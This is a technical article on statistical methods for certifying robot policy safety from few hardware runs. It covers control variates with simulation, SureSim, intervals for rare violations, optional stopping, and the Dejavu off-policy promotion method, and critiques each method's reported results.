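Suppose engineers want to know the walking robot's average largest tilt during a crossing. The average is 14 degrees in 39 hardware crossings, 12 in simulations of the same 39 crossings, and 10 in 1,000 further simulated crossings. The 39 crossings were probably harder than usual, which would make the hardware average too high. If an extra degree of tilt in simulation goes with about 0.8 of a degree on hardware, the engineers multiply the 2-degree difference between the simulated averages by 0.8 and subtract the result from 14, which gives 12.4 degrees.

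The 12 and the 10 both come from the simulator, so a constant error cancels out. A simulator that understated every tilt by five degrees would give the same correction.

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. With n paired runs and k simulated-only runs, the estimate is

(1/n)·Σ(F_i − β·G_i) + (1/k)·Σ β·G'_j

where F_i is the hardware result of paired run i, G_i is its simulated result, and G'_j is the result of simulated-only run j. The number β sets the size of the correction. If all the scenarios come from the operating distribution, the two simulated averages have the same expected value, so they cancel on average for any β fixed in advance. The estimate is then right on average however poor the simulator is.

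A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. The two sums use different runs, so their variances add up to

(1/n)·[Var(F) − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²·Var(G)] + (1/k)·β²·Var(G)

This is smallest when

β = k/(k + n) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

and substituting that value gives

(1/n)·(1 − k/(k + n)·r²)·Var(F)

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the hardware and simulated results. The variance of the plain hardware average is (1/n)·Var(F), so the factor in brackets is the share of that variance that remains. The correlation has to hold across runs of one policy, because a simulator that ranks different policies well may still be poor at predicting which runs of a single policy go badly.

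### How much a correlation saves

With r = 0.8 and 1,000 simulated-only runs, 39 paired runs give a variance factor of 0.384. Dividing this by 39 gives 0.0098, just under 1/100, so the 39 paired runs are as precise as 100 ordinary hardware runs. With r = 0.3, the engineers need 92 paired runs for the same precision, so pairing saves only 8 hardware runs and is hardly worth the effort.

| Correlation r | Paired runs needed with 100 simulated-only runs | With 1,000 | With unlimited simulation |
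|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 92 | 91 |

(Each entry matches the precision of 100 hardware runs.)

After the first thousand or so simulated runs, only a higher correlation helps much. Random variation on the hardware limits that correlation. In the GoMentum tests, for example, repeated track runs of the same test case gave very different distances. The value of r² can't exceed the share of the variance explained by the recorded conditions. If half the variance in the walking robot's tilt comes from things nobody recorded, such as dust on the floor, r is at most 0.71 and the engineers need at least 50 paired runs to match 100 ordinary ones.

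### Real driving and a walking quadruped

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives replayed in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The real and simulated cars used the same driving policy, and the correlation was above 0.9 for both metrics.

| Scenes and metric | Paired runs | Simulated-only runs | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
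| Intersections, average distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads, nearest distance to another vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curvy roads, average distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

In the first row, the 138 paired runs were as precise as 807 real drives would have been. The last row contains a mistake, because the variances printed in the paper imply a saving of 92%, but with 75 paired and 423 simulated-only runs the formula allows at most 85%, even with a perfect correlation.

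Such high correlations may be hard to achieve for other robots. The simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the real drive, so it probably started with the other cars in the right places. A recording helps less when the simulator has to predict whether a humanoid stumbles.

The quadruped results were much weaker. The team commanded a robot to walk at various speeds and directions and measured its average error in following the command over two seconds. They did 200 paired runs and 400 in simulation only. The correlation between paired errors was 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3%.

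#### Training a network to raise the correlation

The team trained a network, which they call a metric correlator function, to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. Its predictions replace the raw simulated results. After training on 50 of the paired runs, it raised the correlation to 0.62.

Those 50 runs could not also go into the estimate. The network had been fitted to their real results, so it would predict them better than it predicts new runs, and the measured correlation would be too high. That left 150 paired runs. By the variance formula, the correlation had to reach about 0.59 to make up for losing the other 50, so there was little to gain. The reported variance was about 6% lower than that of the plain hardware average, about the same reduction as adding 13 hardware runs to the 200.

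The paper gives a much larger figure, reporting that the same precision would have taken 38% more real tests without simulation. This compares 200 hardware runs with 145 paired ones and leaves out the 50 used for training, which bring the total to 195. The paper's condition for when a correlator is worth using has the same omission. It accounts for the change in correlation but not for the smaller number of paired runs left to average, so a correlator that didn't improve the correlation at all could meet it.

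This drawback disappears if engineers train the correlator on other data. The team tried this with nuPlan, a driving dataset, using a simulation without reactive traffic to predict the results of a more compute-intensive one with it. Both were simulations, so this experiment provides no evidence about real roads. With 565 paired runs and 1,320 runs without reactive traffic, the raw results reduced the variance by up to 22%, and the correlator reduced it by up to 35%. Even a correlator trained only on other types of traffic scene improved the correlation.

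In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement for paired runs. They train a network on related data, such as simulations or results from other robots, to predict the real metric from a description of the scenario. They then average its predictions over many scenarios from the operating distribution and correct that average with real runs not used for training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot arms. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) point out that the method still needs a prediction for every real trial and that its guarantee holds only for large samples.

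### SureSim and the choice of hardware scenes

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, SureSim, for robot arms that pick up and place objects. SureSim uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements (here, hardware scores) with many easily obtained predictions (here, simulated scores).

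The engineers draw n + N scenes from the operating distribution and simulate all of them. They then choose n of the scenes at random and run those on hardware too. If Y_i is the hardware score and f_i the simulated one, the estimate is

(average of f_i over all n + N scenes) + (average of Y_i − f_i over the n hardware scenes)

The second average, called the rectifier, measures the simulator's error and corrects for it. The result equals a control-variate estimate with β fixed at N/(n + N), which is close to 1 when most scenes are only simulated.

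Choosing the hardware scenes at random is essential. Suppose a simulator is right about dry floors but shows no falls on wet tile, where the real robot falls in one crossing out of ten. If the engineers keep the robot off wet tile because it might fall, they will find no difference between simulation and hardware, so the rectifier will be zero and the estimate will leave out the falls on wet tile.

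#### Trials saved on a real arm

The team tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0, if the robot didn't grasp the object, to 1, if it completed the task. To make the paired scores agree more closely, they used the same random seed in simulation and on hardware, and for each real run they averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different starting positions. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level.

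| Policy | Correlation | Simulated-only runs | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained to move a tomato and tested on many objects | 0.70 | 700 | Over 25% |
| π0, a general-purpose policy, from four starting positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | Over 20% |
| π0, from the three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 2,100 | None |

For the diffusion policy, simulation reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance of the difference between real and simulated scores was about half that of the real scores. In a large sample, this would save nearly half the hardware trials. SureSim saved less because its intervals are valid for small samples and require no assumptions about the scores except their range.

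In the last test, simulation made the estimate less precise. The real robot scored 0.983 on average, so its scores hardly varied, and the simulated scores did not predict which trials would go badly. Subtracting these unrelated scores roughly doubled the variance, from 0.014 to 0.029. The best β for such a low correlation is close to zero, but SureSim's is fixed near 1.

A hedged version, SureSim-UB, limits this kind of loss by splitting the allowed error between two intervals. For 90% confidence, the SureSim interval may miss the true value 7.5% of the time, and an interval from the hardware trials alone may miss it 2.5% of the time. Together, the two intervals both contain the true value at least 90% of the time, so the engineers can report their overlap. Under a normal approximation, if the simulator is useless, the overlap is at most about a third wider than an ordinary 90% interval from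 the hardware trials.

The experiments did not fully meet SureSim's requirement for random selection. The 60 hardware scenes came from the team's 120 objects, but the simulated-only scenes used objects from an existing library of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed the library objects that had no counterpart in their set, and say a large collection of real objects with matching models doesn't yet exist.

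Using different objects in simulation probably affected the estimates. From four starting positions, π0 scored 0.825 on hardware and 0.820 in simulation with the same objects, but only 0.772 in simulation with the library objects. These averages give a SureSim estimate of 0.778, almost five points below the hardware average. If the library objects were harder to pick up, the correction made the estimate worse for the kind of object the team had tested. An easier library would have raised the estimate instead, which would be more dangerous for a safety metric.

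### Intervals from a few dozen paired runs

*Sim2Val* builds its confidence intervals from an estimated variance, using either a normal approximation or Chebyshev's inequality. That variance depends on a correlation the engineers must also estimate. If 39 paired runs show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about 0.65 to 0.89. The 39 runs could therefore be worth anywhere from 65 to 165 ordinary hardware runs.

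If the estimated variance is too low, the interval will be too narrow and will miss the true average more often than stated. Badithela and colleagues checked this with two versions of a simulator that differed in lighting, treating one as the real world. The share of control-variate intervals that contained the true average seemed to fall as they added simulated runs. They used only 400 held-out scenes to determine the true average, so the result is imprecise, but it still shows why a narrow interval from a few paired runs may not be reliable.

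### When the paired runs contain no violation

Both methods estimate averages. A violation rate is also an average, with each run scored 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. It may therefore seem that 39 paired runs with r = 0.8 can replace 100 hardware runs in a safety test too.

If violations are rare, a few hardware runs can't be used to estimate the correlation between hardware and simulated results. Suppose none of the 39 hardware runs contains a violation. Then F_i, the hardware result of run i, is zero for every run, so the hardware results have no variance and no covariance with the simulated ones. The formula for the correlation becomes zero divided by zero, and a normal-approximation interval computed from the hardware results runs from 0% to 0%. Yet a robot with a true violation rate of 5% would have no violations in 39 runs about 14% of the time.

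A single violation removes the division by zero, but the interval stays unreliable until there are many more. A robot with a 1% violation rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation, so a nominal 95% interval of this kind would be wrong at least 37% of the time. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that when the expected number of events was 15, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 91.9% of the time with the normal approximation and 96.3% of the time with the Clopper-Pearson method. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) also finds that the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than necessary but contains the true rate at least as often as stated.

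Chen and Weng review two other intervals that remain valid in small samples and work for any metric with a known range. Hoeffding's inequality uses only that range, while the empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the measured variance. When no violations occur, both give much higher bounds than the exact method.

| Method | 95% upper bound after 39 runs without a violation | After 299 runs |
|---|---|---|
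| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Hoeffding | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 22.7% | 2.9% |

SureSim uses a betting-based interval, which is valid even for small samples. The interval would still hold if 39 hardware runs produced no violations, but simulation could not bring its upper bound below 7.4%.

To see why, suppose the simulator also shows no violation in a million runs. The real robot might still violate the constraint in 7% of runs, in a way the simulator can't reproduce, like Digit's backward falls. That robot would complete 39 hardware runs without a violation 5.9% of the time. A method that reported a bound below 7% on this evidence would be wrong for that robot more than 5% of the time, so its confidence would be below 95%. The same argument applies to any number of simulated runs. Showing that the violation rate is at most 1% still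 takes 299 hardware runs without a violation, unless the engineers assume something about the simulator, such as a limit on the distribution shift.

#### Why simulated violations correlate poorly with real ones

The correlation between real and simulated violations may be low even when there are enough violations to estimate it. Suppose a robot violates a constraint in 1% of real runs and 1% of simulated ones, and half of the real violations also occur in the paired simulation. The correlation is then about 0.5, which reduces the number of hardware runs needed by at most a quarter. For a correlation of 0.8, the simulator would have to reproduce about 80% of the real violations in the paired runs and produce few false ones.

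The GoMentum results suggest this is difficult. If the violation rates measured there held for all test cases, the correlation between simulated and real violations would be about 0.3. If only 1% of the simulated passes were unsafe on the track, the correlation would be almost 0.6. The π0 policy had a similar problem on the easier starting positions, where its few bad hardware trials were not the ones the simulator predicted.

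### Metrics that give a value in every run

Continuous safety metrics, such as the largest tilt, the peak contact force or the smallest distance to a pedestrian, avoid the division by zero because they vary even between safe runs. A few dozen paired runs are usually enough for a rough estimate of the correlation. If the metric has a known range, a finite-sample interval for its average is still valid. If it has no upper limit, as with force, engineers would need to justify a maximum or cap the values at a chosen limit.

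The average of such a metric gives little information about violations, though. A robot that tilts to 12 degrees in every crossing has almost the same average as one that tilts to 11 degrees in 97% of crossings and falls at 45 degrees in the other 3%. Without further assumptions, an average of at most 12.5 degrees implies only that the robot reaches 45 degrees in no more than 12.5/45, or 28%, of crossings.

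The driving results have the same limitation. With the help of simulation, the team estimated that the average nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections was 9.6, presumably in metres. The distances in individual drives had a standard deviation of about 12, so many cars must have come much closer than average. A more precise average doesn't show how many came within half a metre. Luo and colleagues say that measuring the tail and testing known failure modes are also critical, but outside the scope of their work. They suggest extending the method to measures such as conditional value at risk, which averages a chosen share of all outcomes, starting from the worst.

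A compromise is to estimate the rate of near misses, which are more common than violations. The nuPlan experiment included one such metric, the share of scenes in which the time to collision fell below one second. Its raw correlation at intersections was about 0.43, enough to reduce the variance by roughly 13%. For the walking robot, engineers could estimate how often the tilt exceeds 25 degrees. If this happens in a tenth of crossings, 100 paired runs should contain about ten cases. Estimating the fall rate from these cases still requires extrapolation, as in extreme value theory.

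### Estimating each scenario separately

An overall average can also hide a dangerous scenario that the robot rarely meets. Luo and colleagues note that separate estimates for particular operating conditions can reveal such weaknesses. *SCAPE* (2026) estimates performance scenario by scenario.

Separate estimates for each floor type also make it easier to move the robot from an office to a restaurant kitchen, because engineers can reweight them to match the kitchen's mix of floors. Each estimate still has to hold in the kitchen, and it might not if the tiles there are greasy as well as wet.

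The disadvantage is that each estimate uses fewer hardware runs. If engineers divide 39 paired runs equally among ten kinds of floor, they have about four for each, too few to estimate a correlation. The correlation may also be lower on any one floor than overall, because a simulator can get a high overall correlation just by predicting that wet tile is worse than carpet. That prediction helps correct for a sample with too much wet tile, but it doesn't help predict which wet-tile crossings will go badly.

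## Testing a new policy on data from the old one

Most of the bounds so far apply to one fixed policy and a number of hardware trials chosen in advance. In practice, engineers often check after every run and stop when the results look good, which can make a robot look safer than it is. They also retrain the policy partway through a campaign and may want to keep the earlier runs, which can have the same effect.

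### Checking the bound after every run

Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the walking robot falls in at most 10% of crossings. It recalculates the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every crossing and stops as soon as the bound is 10% or lower. A robot with a true fall rate of exactly 10% should pass at most 5% of the time, but it passes more than twice that often within 100 crossings.

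| Falls so far | Crossing at which the bound reaches 10% | Chance that the robot has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 46 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 61 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 76 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 89 | 11.5% |

Each row would be a valid test if the team had chosen it beforehand. But the team checks after every crossing, so it runs each test in turn until the robot passes one. If the team kept testing indefinitely, this robot would be certain to pass eventually, because its observed fall rate would at some point drop far enough below 10% by chance.

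Statisticians call this optional stopping. Chen and Weng point out that it invalidates any test designed for a fixed sample size. A team can plan a few looks in advance and divide the 5% among them, but then it has to keep to the plan.

### Counting runs from before a retraining

When a team retrains a policy, it has to start counting trials again. Suppose a robot completes 250 crossings without a fall, the team retrains it to walk faster, and it then completes another 49 without a fall. The upper bound on the new policy's fall rate is 5.9%, based on those 49 crossings alone. Including the earlier 250 would lower the bound to 1%, but it would also assume that the new policy falls no more often than the old one, which is what the team is trying to test.

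Testing a new policy from scratch is expensive, and its first runs are often the most dangerous. Runs of the old policy contain some information about the new one, because the old policy sometimes did what the new one would have done. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that uses only runs of a safe policy already in service to decide whether a policy trained in simulation may replace it. The new policy doesn't control the robot until it has passed.

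### Reweighting the old runs

Dejavu relies on importance weighting, which requires policies that choose their actions at random with known probabilities. Suppose that at the edge of a wet patch, the old policy takes a short step 80% of the time and a long step 20%. The new policy takes the short step 40% of the time and the long one 60%. In 1,000 crossings with the old policy, the robot slipped on 8 of its 800 short steps and 20 of its 200 long ones.

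The new policy takes short steps half as often as the old one and long steps three times as often, so the engineers count each slip on a short step as half a slip and each slip on a long step as three. The weighted total is 8 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 64, so the new policy would slip in an estimated 6.4% of crossings, compared with 2.8% for the old one. The engineers need only the probability that each policy chooses each action, which they can calculate exactly. They don't need a model of the floor, because a long step is equally likely to slip whichever policy takes it.

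In a run with many decisions, the ratios multiply. If the robot was in state s_i and took action a_i at step i, the weight at step t is

ρ_t = Π (from i = 0 to t) π_new(a_i | s_i) / π_old(a_i | s_i)

Each step also has a cost c_t, such as 1 if the robot broke a constraint and 0 if it didn't. The weighted cost of a run is

X = Σ γ^t · min(ρ_t, ρ_max) · c_t

where γ is a discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments, that makes later costs count for less. If the weights never exceed ρ_max, the average of X over runs of the old policy is the new policy's expected discounted cost over the recorded steps.

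The limit ρ_max, called the clip, is needed because weights can grow very quickly. A ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800 after 100 steps, so a single run could outweigh thousands of others. The clip also gives X a known maximum, which Dejavu's confidence bound requires. Tangri and Calliess set the clip at about 2.72 in the experiments.

Clipping can only reduce the estimated cost, so it makes the new policy look safer. The safety proof therefore assumes that no weight reaches the clipping threshold. Under that assumption, no run is more than 2.72 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so the new policy's expected cost is at most 2.72 times the old policy's. The weights refine this rough limit by accounting for which runs had high costs. To keep the weights small, training penalises the new policy for differing from the old one.

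Some other methods clip each step's ratio instead of the product of the ratios. With a clip of 1, their estimates could never exceed the old policy's cost, so they could not detect a more dangerous new policy.

### A bound that allows stopping at any time

Dejavu next calculates an upper confidence bound on the average of X, using a method based on betting. It divides each run's X by its largest possible value to get a score Y between 0 and 1. To test whether the average score could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that the score will be below m. After run n, the gambler has

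K_n = K_(n−1) · (1 + λ_n · (m − Y_n))

where λ_n is the size of the bet, small enough that the gambler can't go into debt.

If the true average is m, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected capital does not grow. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. If it reaches 20, the engineers can reject m at 95% confidence. The 5% limit covers the whole sequence of runs, however long, so they can check after every run and stop whenever they like. Repeating the calculation for every possible m gives an upper bound on the true average after each run. This series of bounds is called a confidence sequence.

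The betting test is closely related to counting violation-free trials. Suppose Y is 1 for a fall and 0 for a clean crossing, and the gambler bets against a fall rate of 10%. The largest possible bet multiplies the capital by 1/0.9 after each clean crossing, so the capital passes 20 after 29 clean crossings, the same number the fixed-sample test requires. But with this bet, a single fall reduces the capital to zero, and it can't recover.

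With a bet half that size, a fall only halves the capital, but the robot needs 56 crossings without a fall to pass. With one fall it passes after 70 crossings, and with two after 84, compared with 46 and 61 in the table above. The test needs these extra crossings because it allows the results to be checked at any time. Dejavu never bets more than half the maximum and adjusts its bets to how much the scores have varied so far.

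### Replacing one policy after another

While the old policy does its normal work, Dejavu checks the bound on the candidate after every 32 or 64 runs. It promotes the candidate, meaning that the candidate replaces the old policy, once

upper bound on the average of X + allowance for costs after the recorded steps ≤ cost limit

If the candidate hasn't passed after a set number of additional runs, Dejavu rejects it and keeps the old policy. Dejavu can also reject a candidate early if it seems unlikely to pass, which may discard a good policy but can't put an unsafe one into service.

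Engineers may want to keep replacing the policy for years. If every test had a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe candidate, the total after 20 tests could reach 100%. Dejavu therefore has a lifetime budget, which was 0.075 in the experiments. In the simplest schedule, test number k gets

0.075 / (k · (k + 1))

so the first three tests get 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. However many tests follow, the total never exceeds 0.075. The drawback is that later tests become very strict. The tenth gets only 0.00068, so the gambler's capital would have to reach almost 1,500 before Dejavu could promote the candidate.

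To avoid this, Dejavu passes a test's share of the budget on to the next test when that test promotes a candidate. The share covers the risk of promoting an unsafe policy. If the promoted policy is safe, no error has occurred, so the share is still available. If it is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. The first test gets about 0.019, because some of the budget stays in reserve in case of a refusal. If every candidate passes, the next two tests get 0.027 and 0.032, and the share keeps rising towards 0.048.

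After a refusal, the next candidate gets part of the reserve, and Dejavu scores it on the runs already collected. This reuse is valid only if those runs had no influence on the new candidate. Engineers can't watch the old policy stumble, retrain the candidate to fix the problem, and then test it on the same runs. They can't even use the fact that the last candidate failed. Many robot teams would find this rule hard to follow, since learning from the robot in service is an obvious way to improve the next policy.

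The first policy has no predecessor, so it needs a test on its own runs unless the engineers already know that it is safe. Tangri and Calliess allow this test an error of 0.025. With this error and the lifetime budget combined, the chance that the system ever runs a policy whose expected cost is above the limit is at most 10%.

### Results on three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard benchmarks, with 20 random seeds for each. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a simulated robot has to run fast but is penalized for each step above 3.21 m/s. In PointGoal, an agent has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and in IcyLake it has to cross a 4 × 4 grid without landing on icy tiles.

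The "production" environment, the paper's term for the system in service, was a second simulation in all three benchmarks, so there are no hardware results yet. For HalfCheetahVelocity, the second simulation had stronger actuators and usually less damping than the one used for training.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production budget, in steps | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
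| Average use by Dejavu, in steps | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Most new runs per test | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Average share of weight left after clipping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. However, 20 seeds are too few to confirm a limit of 10%, because even if none had led to an unsafe promotion, the upper confidence bound on the chance of one would be 13.9%.

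The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Without the clip, the weights would average exactly 1 at every step, so an average below 1 means that the clip removed some of the weight. The proof assumes that the clip never removes weight, but it did on all three benchmarks. In the worst case, where all the lost weight belonged to steps that broke the constraint, the paper's formula implies that the test could have understated a candidate's cost by up to about 20 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8 on PointGoal and 1.3 on IcyLake. The HalfCheetahVelocity figure is four times the cost limit for that benchmark, and the other two are about as large as their limits.

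The true error was probably much smaller, because Tangri and Calliess also estimated each promoted policy's cost directly from hundreds or thousands of separate production episodes. That check is the best evidence that the promoted policies were safe. A team with a real robot could do the same only by running the new policy many times, which Dejavu is meant to avoid.

The allowance for later costs is also a problem on IcyLake, where it would make every candidate fail. With 100 recorded steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives an allowance of 36.6, but the cost limit is 1.4. The team presumably left the allowance out because an IcyLake episode ends after 100 steps, though the paper doesn't state this reason.

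#### The three other methods

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains the policy directly in production and bounds how far each update can exceed the cost limit. It earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

With SPiDR, the penalty-based training method of As and colleagues, every retrained policy went into service without a test. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. The results table lists it as using no production data, but the team had chosen the size of its penalty by trying up to five values on three production seeds each. SPiDR's guarantee requires a penalty large enough to cover the real sim-to-real gap, and the size of that gap can't be determined from simulation alone. Unlike Dejavu, SPiDR has passed hardware trials. Besides the Go1 experiment, As and colleagues ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car. SPiDR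 satisfied the constraint there, while ordinary domain randomization violated it and often overshot the target.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced HCPI, the method closest to Dejavu. HCPI uses a fifth of the production runs to find a candidate and the rest to test it. The split is necessary because testing two candidates on the same runs can double the chance of a false pass. Dejavu finds its candidates in simulation, so it can use all its production runs for testing.

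HCPI was safe in the comparison but hardly improved the policy, likely in part because Tangri and Calliess used its most cautious bound. In an experiment by Thomas and colleagues, that bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at any sample size, although its permitted error rate was 5%.

HCPI also doesn't cap the total chance of error across all its tests. The original paper stated that the chance of an error over k rounds was at most twice the error allowed per test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the multiplier from two to k. At the 0.075 per test used here, the upper limit reaches 100% at the 14th test, and HCPI had enough data for about 30 tests on the two longer benchmarks.

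### What the simulator changes

Dejavu's error limit does not depend on the simulator, because the weighted costs all come from production runs. A poor simulator does make it harder to find candidates that can pass. If the simulator is too optimistic, training may produce a policy that meets the cost limit in simulation but not in production. Dejavu will usually reject such a policy, no matter how many runs it collects.

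Even a safe candidate may need more runs than the test allows if its expected cost is close to the cost limit. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a weighted cost could be as high as 272, while the limit was 5. By the paper's formula, a candidate with an expected cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs on average to pass the first test, twice the number allowed. One with an expected cost of 1 would need at least 530. A single test will therefore rarely promote a candidate with an expected cost much above 3. An accurate simulator helps because engineers can use it to find policies with expected costs further below the limit.

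### Using Dejavu on a real robot

The old and new policies must overlap, meaning the old policy must sometimes take every action the new one might take. Engineers often switch off a policy's randomness when they deploy it, so it always chooses the same action in a given state. The old runs then provide no information about any other action in that state.

Even when the policies are random, they have to be very similar. Suppose a quadruped's policy sets 12 joint targets 50 times a second and adds independent random noise to each. If retraining shifts every target by just 1% of the noise's standard deviation, clipping the weights at 2.72 removes about 16% of the total weight by the end of a 20-second run. To change the robot's gait, a team would have to make many small updates and test each one, or test much shorter runs.

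Adding more noise would increase the overlap but make the robot in service less steady. For a humanoid, the noise needed to test a new policy could cause falls.

The runs must also be independent and start from the same distribution of states, but a delivery robot starts each trip wherever the last one ended. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run without resets and change over time, and leave those cases to future work. If a knee joint wears out over 1,000 runs, the early data come from a robot in better condition than the one that will use the new policy.

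This much data can be collected fairly quickly. Ten million steps at 50 steps a second is about 56 hours of operation, and the robot can do useful work during that time. A small fleet could collect the data in a day if the robots were similar enough to be treated as one robot.

#### Expected cost and rare accidents

Dejavu's constraint, like SPiDR's, is on expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it despite rare but severe violations. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a policy with a cost of 5 in every run has the same expected cost as one with a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 100 in the rest, so both are equally safe by Dejavu's measure.

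Engineers could instead set the cost to 1 for the first violation in a run and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The expected cost would then be the violation rate. To show at 95% confidence that the new policy's rate is at most 1%, Dejavu would need about 1,620 runs of the old policy without a violation, while testing the new policy directly would take 299. Dejavu needs more runs because a single violation could count as up to 2.72 violations and because it limits its bets to half the maximum.

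### Betting with simulators on the new policy's own runs

Once a new policy is running on the robot, engineers can use simulators to place better bets on its results. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) first used simulated results to set the weight of each real run in an average, which gave an estimate without a confidence interval. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) then combined the idea with confidence sequences, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, by the same two researchers, tested the combined method on robot data.

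They start with a collection of simulators, each of which supplies a predicted average score and a predicted variance. Before each real run, the method combines these into one average M and one variance V, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the earlier real runs well. The bet against a candidate value m is then

λ = κ · (M − m) / (V + (M − m)²)

within limits that keep the gambler out of debt, where κ sets how bold the bets are. In this version, a positive bet wins when the real score is above m. The formula bets more when the prediction is far from m and less when the results are likely to vary.

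Only the real runs change the gambler's capital, so the interval keeps its confidence level even if every simulator is wrong. With bad simulators, the interval shrinks more slowly. Unlike control variates and SureSim, the method doesn't need paired runs.

Chen and Weng tested how accurately a Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands. They also used existing results from a Unitree Go2 quadruped hit by a swinging weight and from a wheeled robot arm. Across these and artificial data, their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods with a valid guarantee. The difference was 32% with at most 30 runs and only 10% with at most ten.

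For the Go2 and the robot arm, the "simulators" were standard probability distributions unrelated to the robots. The narrower intervals came from a better way of choosing bets, so they are not evidence that physics simulation helped. For the G1, the team used three versions of a MuJoCo simulation with different physical parameters, such as joint damping. Overall, these three did about as well as far larger collections of artificial distributions, and they did better in the first few runs.

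None of the robot tests measured a violation rate. If the simulators predict a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives the largest permitted bet against a rate of 1%. The robot then passes after about 300 runs without a violation, almost the same as in the fixed-sample test, and the engineers can check the results whenever they like. But a single violation removes nearly all the capital. Even perfect simulators can't reduce the 299 runs, for the same reason they couldn't help when paired runs contained no violation.

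Dejavu can test a new policy without running it on the robot, but it needs hundreds or thousands of runs from a safe robot already in service and a record of the probabilities behind that robot's actions. Chen and Weng's method needs no old policy and no randomness, and a few dozen runs are enough for a rough interval on an average score. However, those runs must use the new policy, so a humanoid would have to make them in a place where it can fall safely.

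For a small update to a robot that already works, a team could use Dejavu to decide whether to try the new policy, then apply a betting-based test to its first runs. If the team has retrained the robot from scratch, the old and new policies will probably be too different for Dejavu, so the team will have to test the new policy directly.
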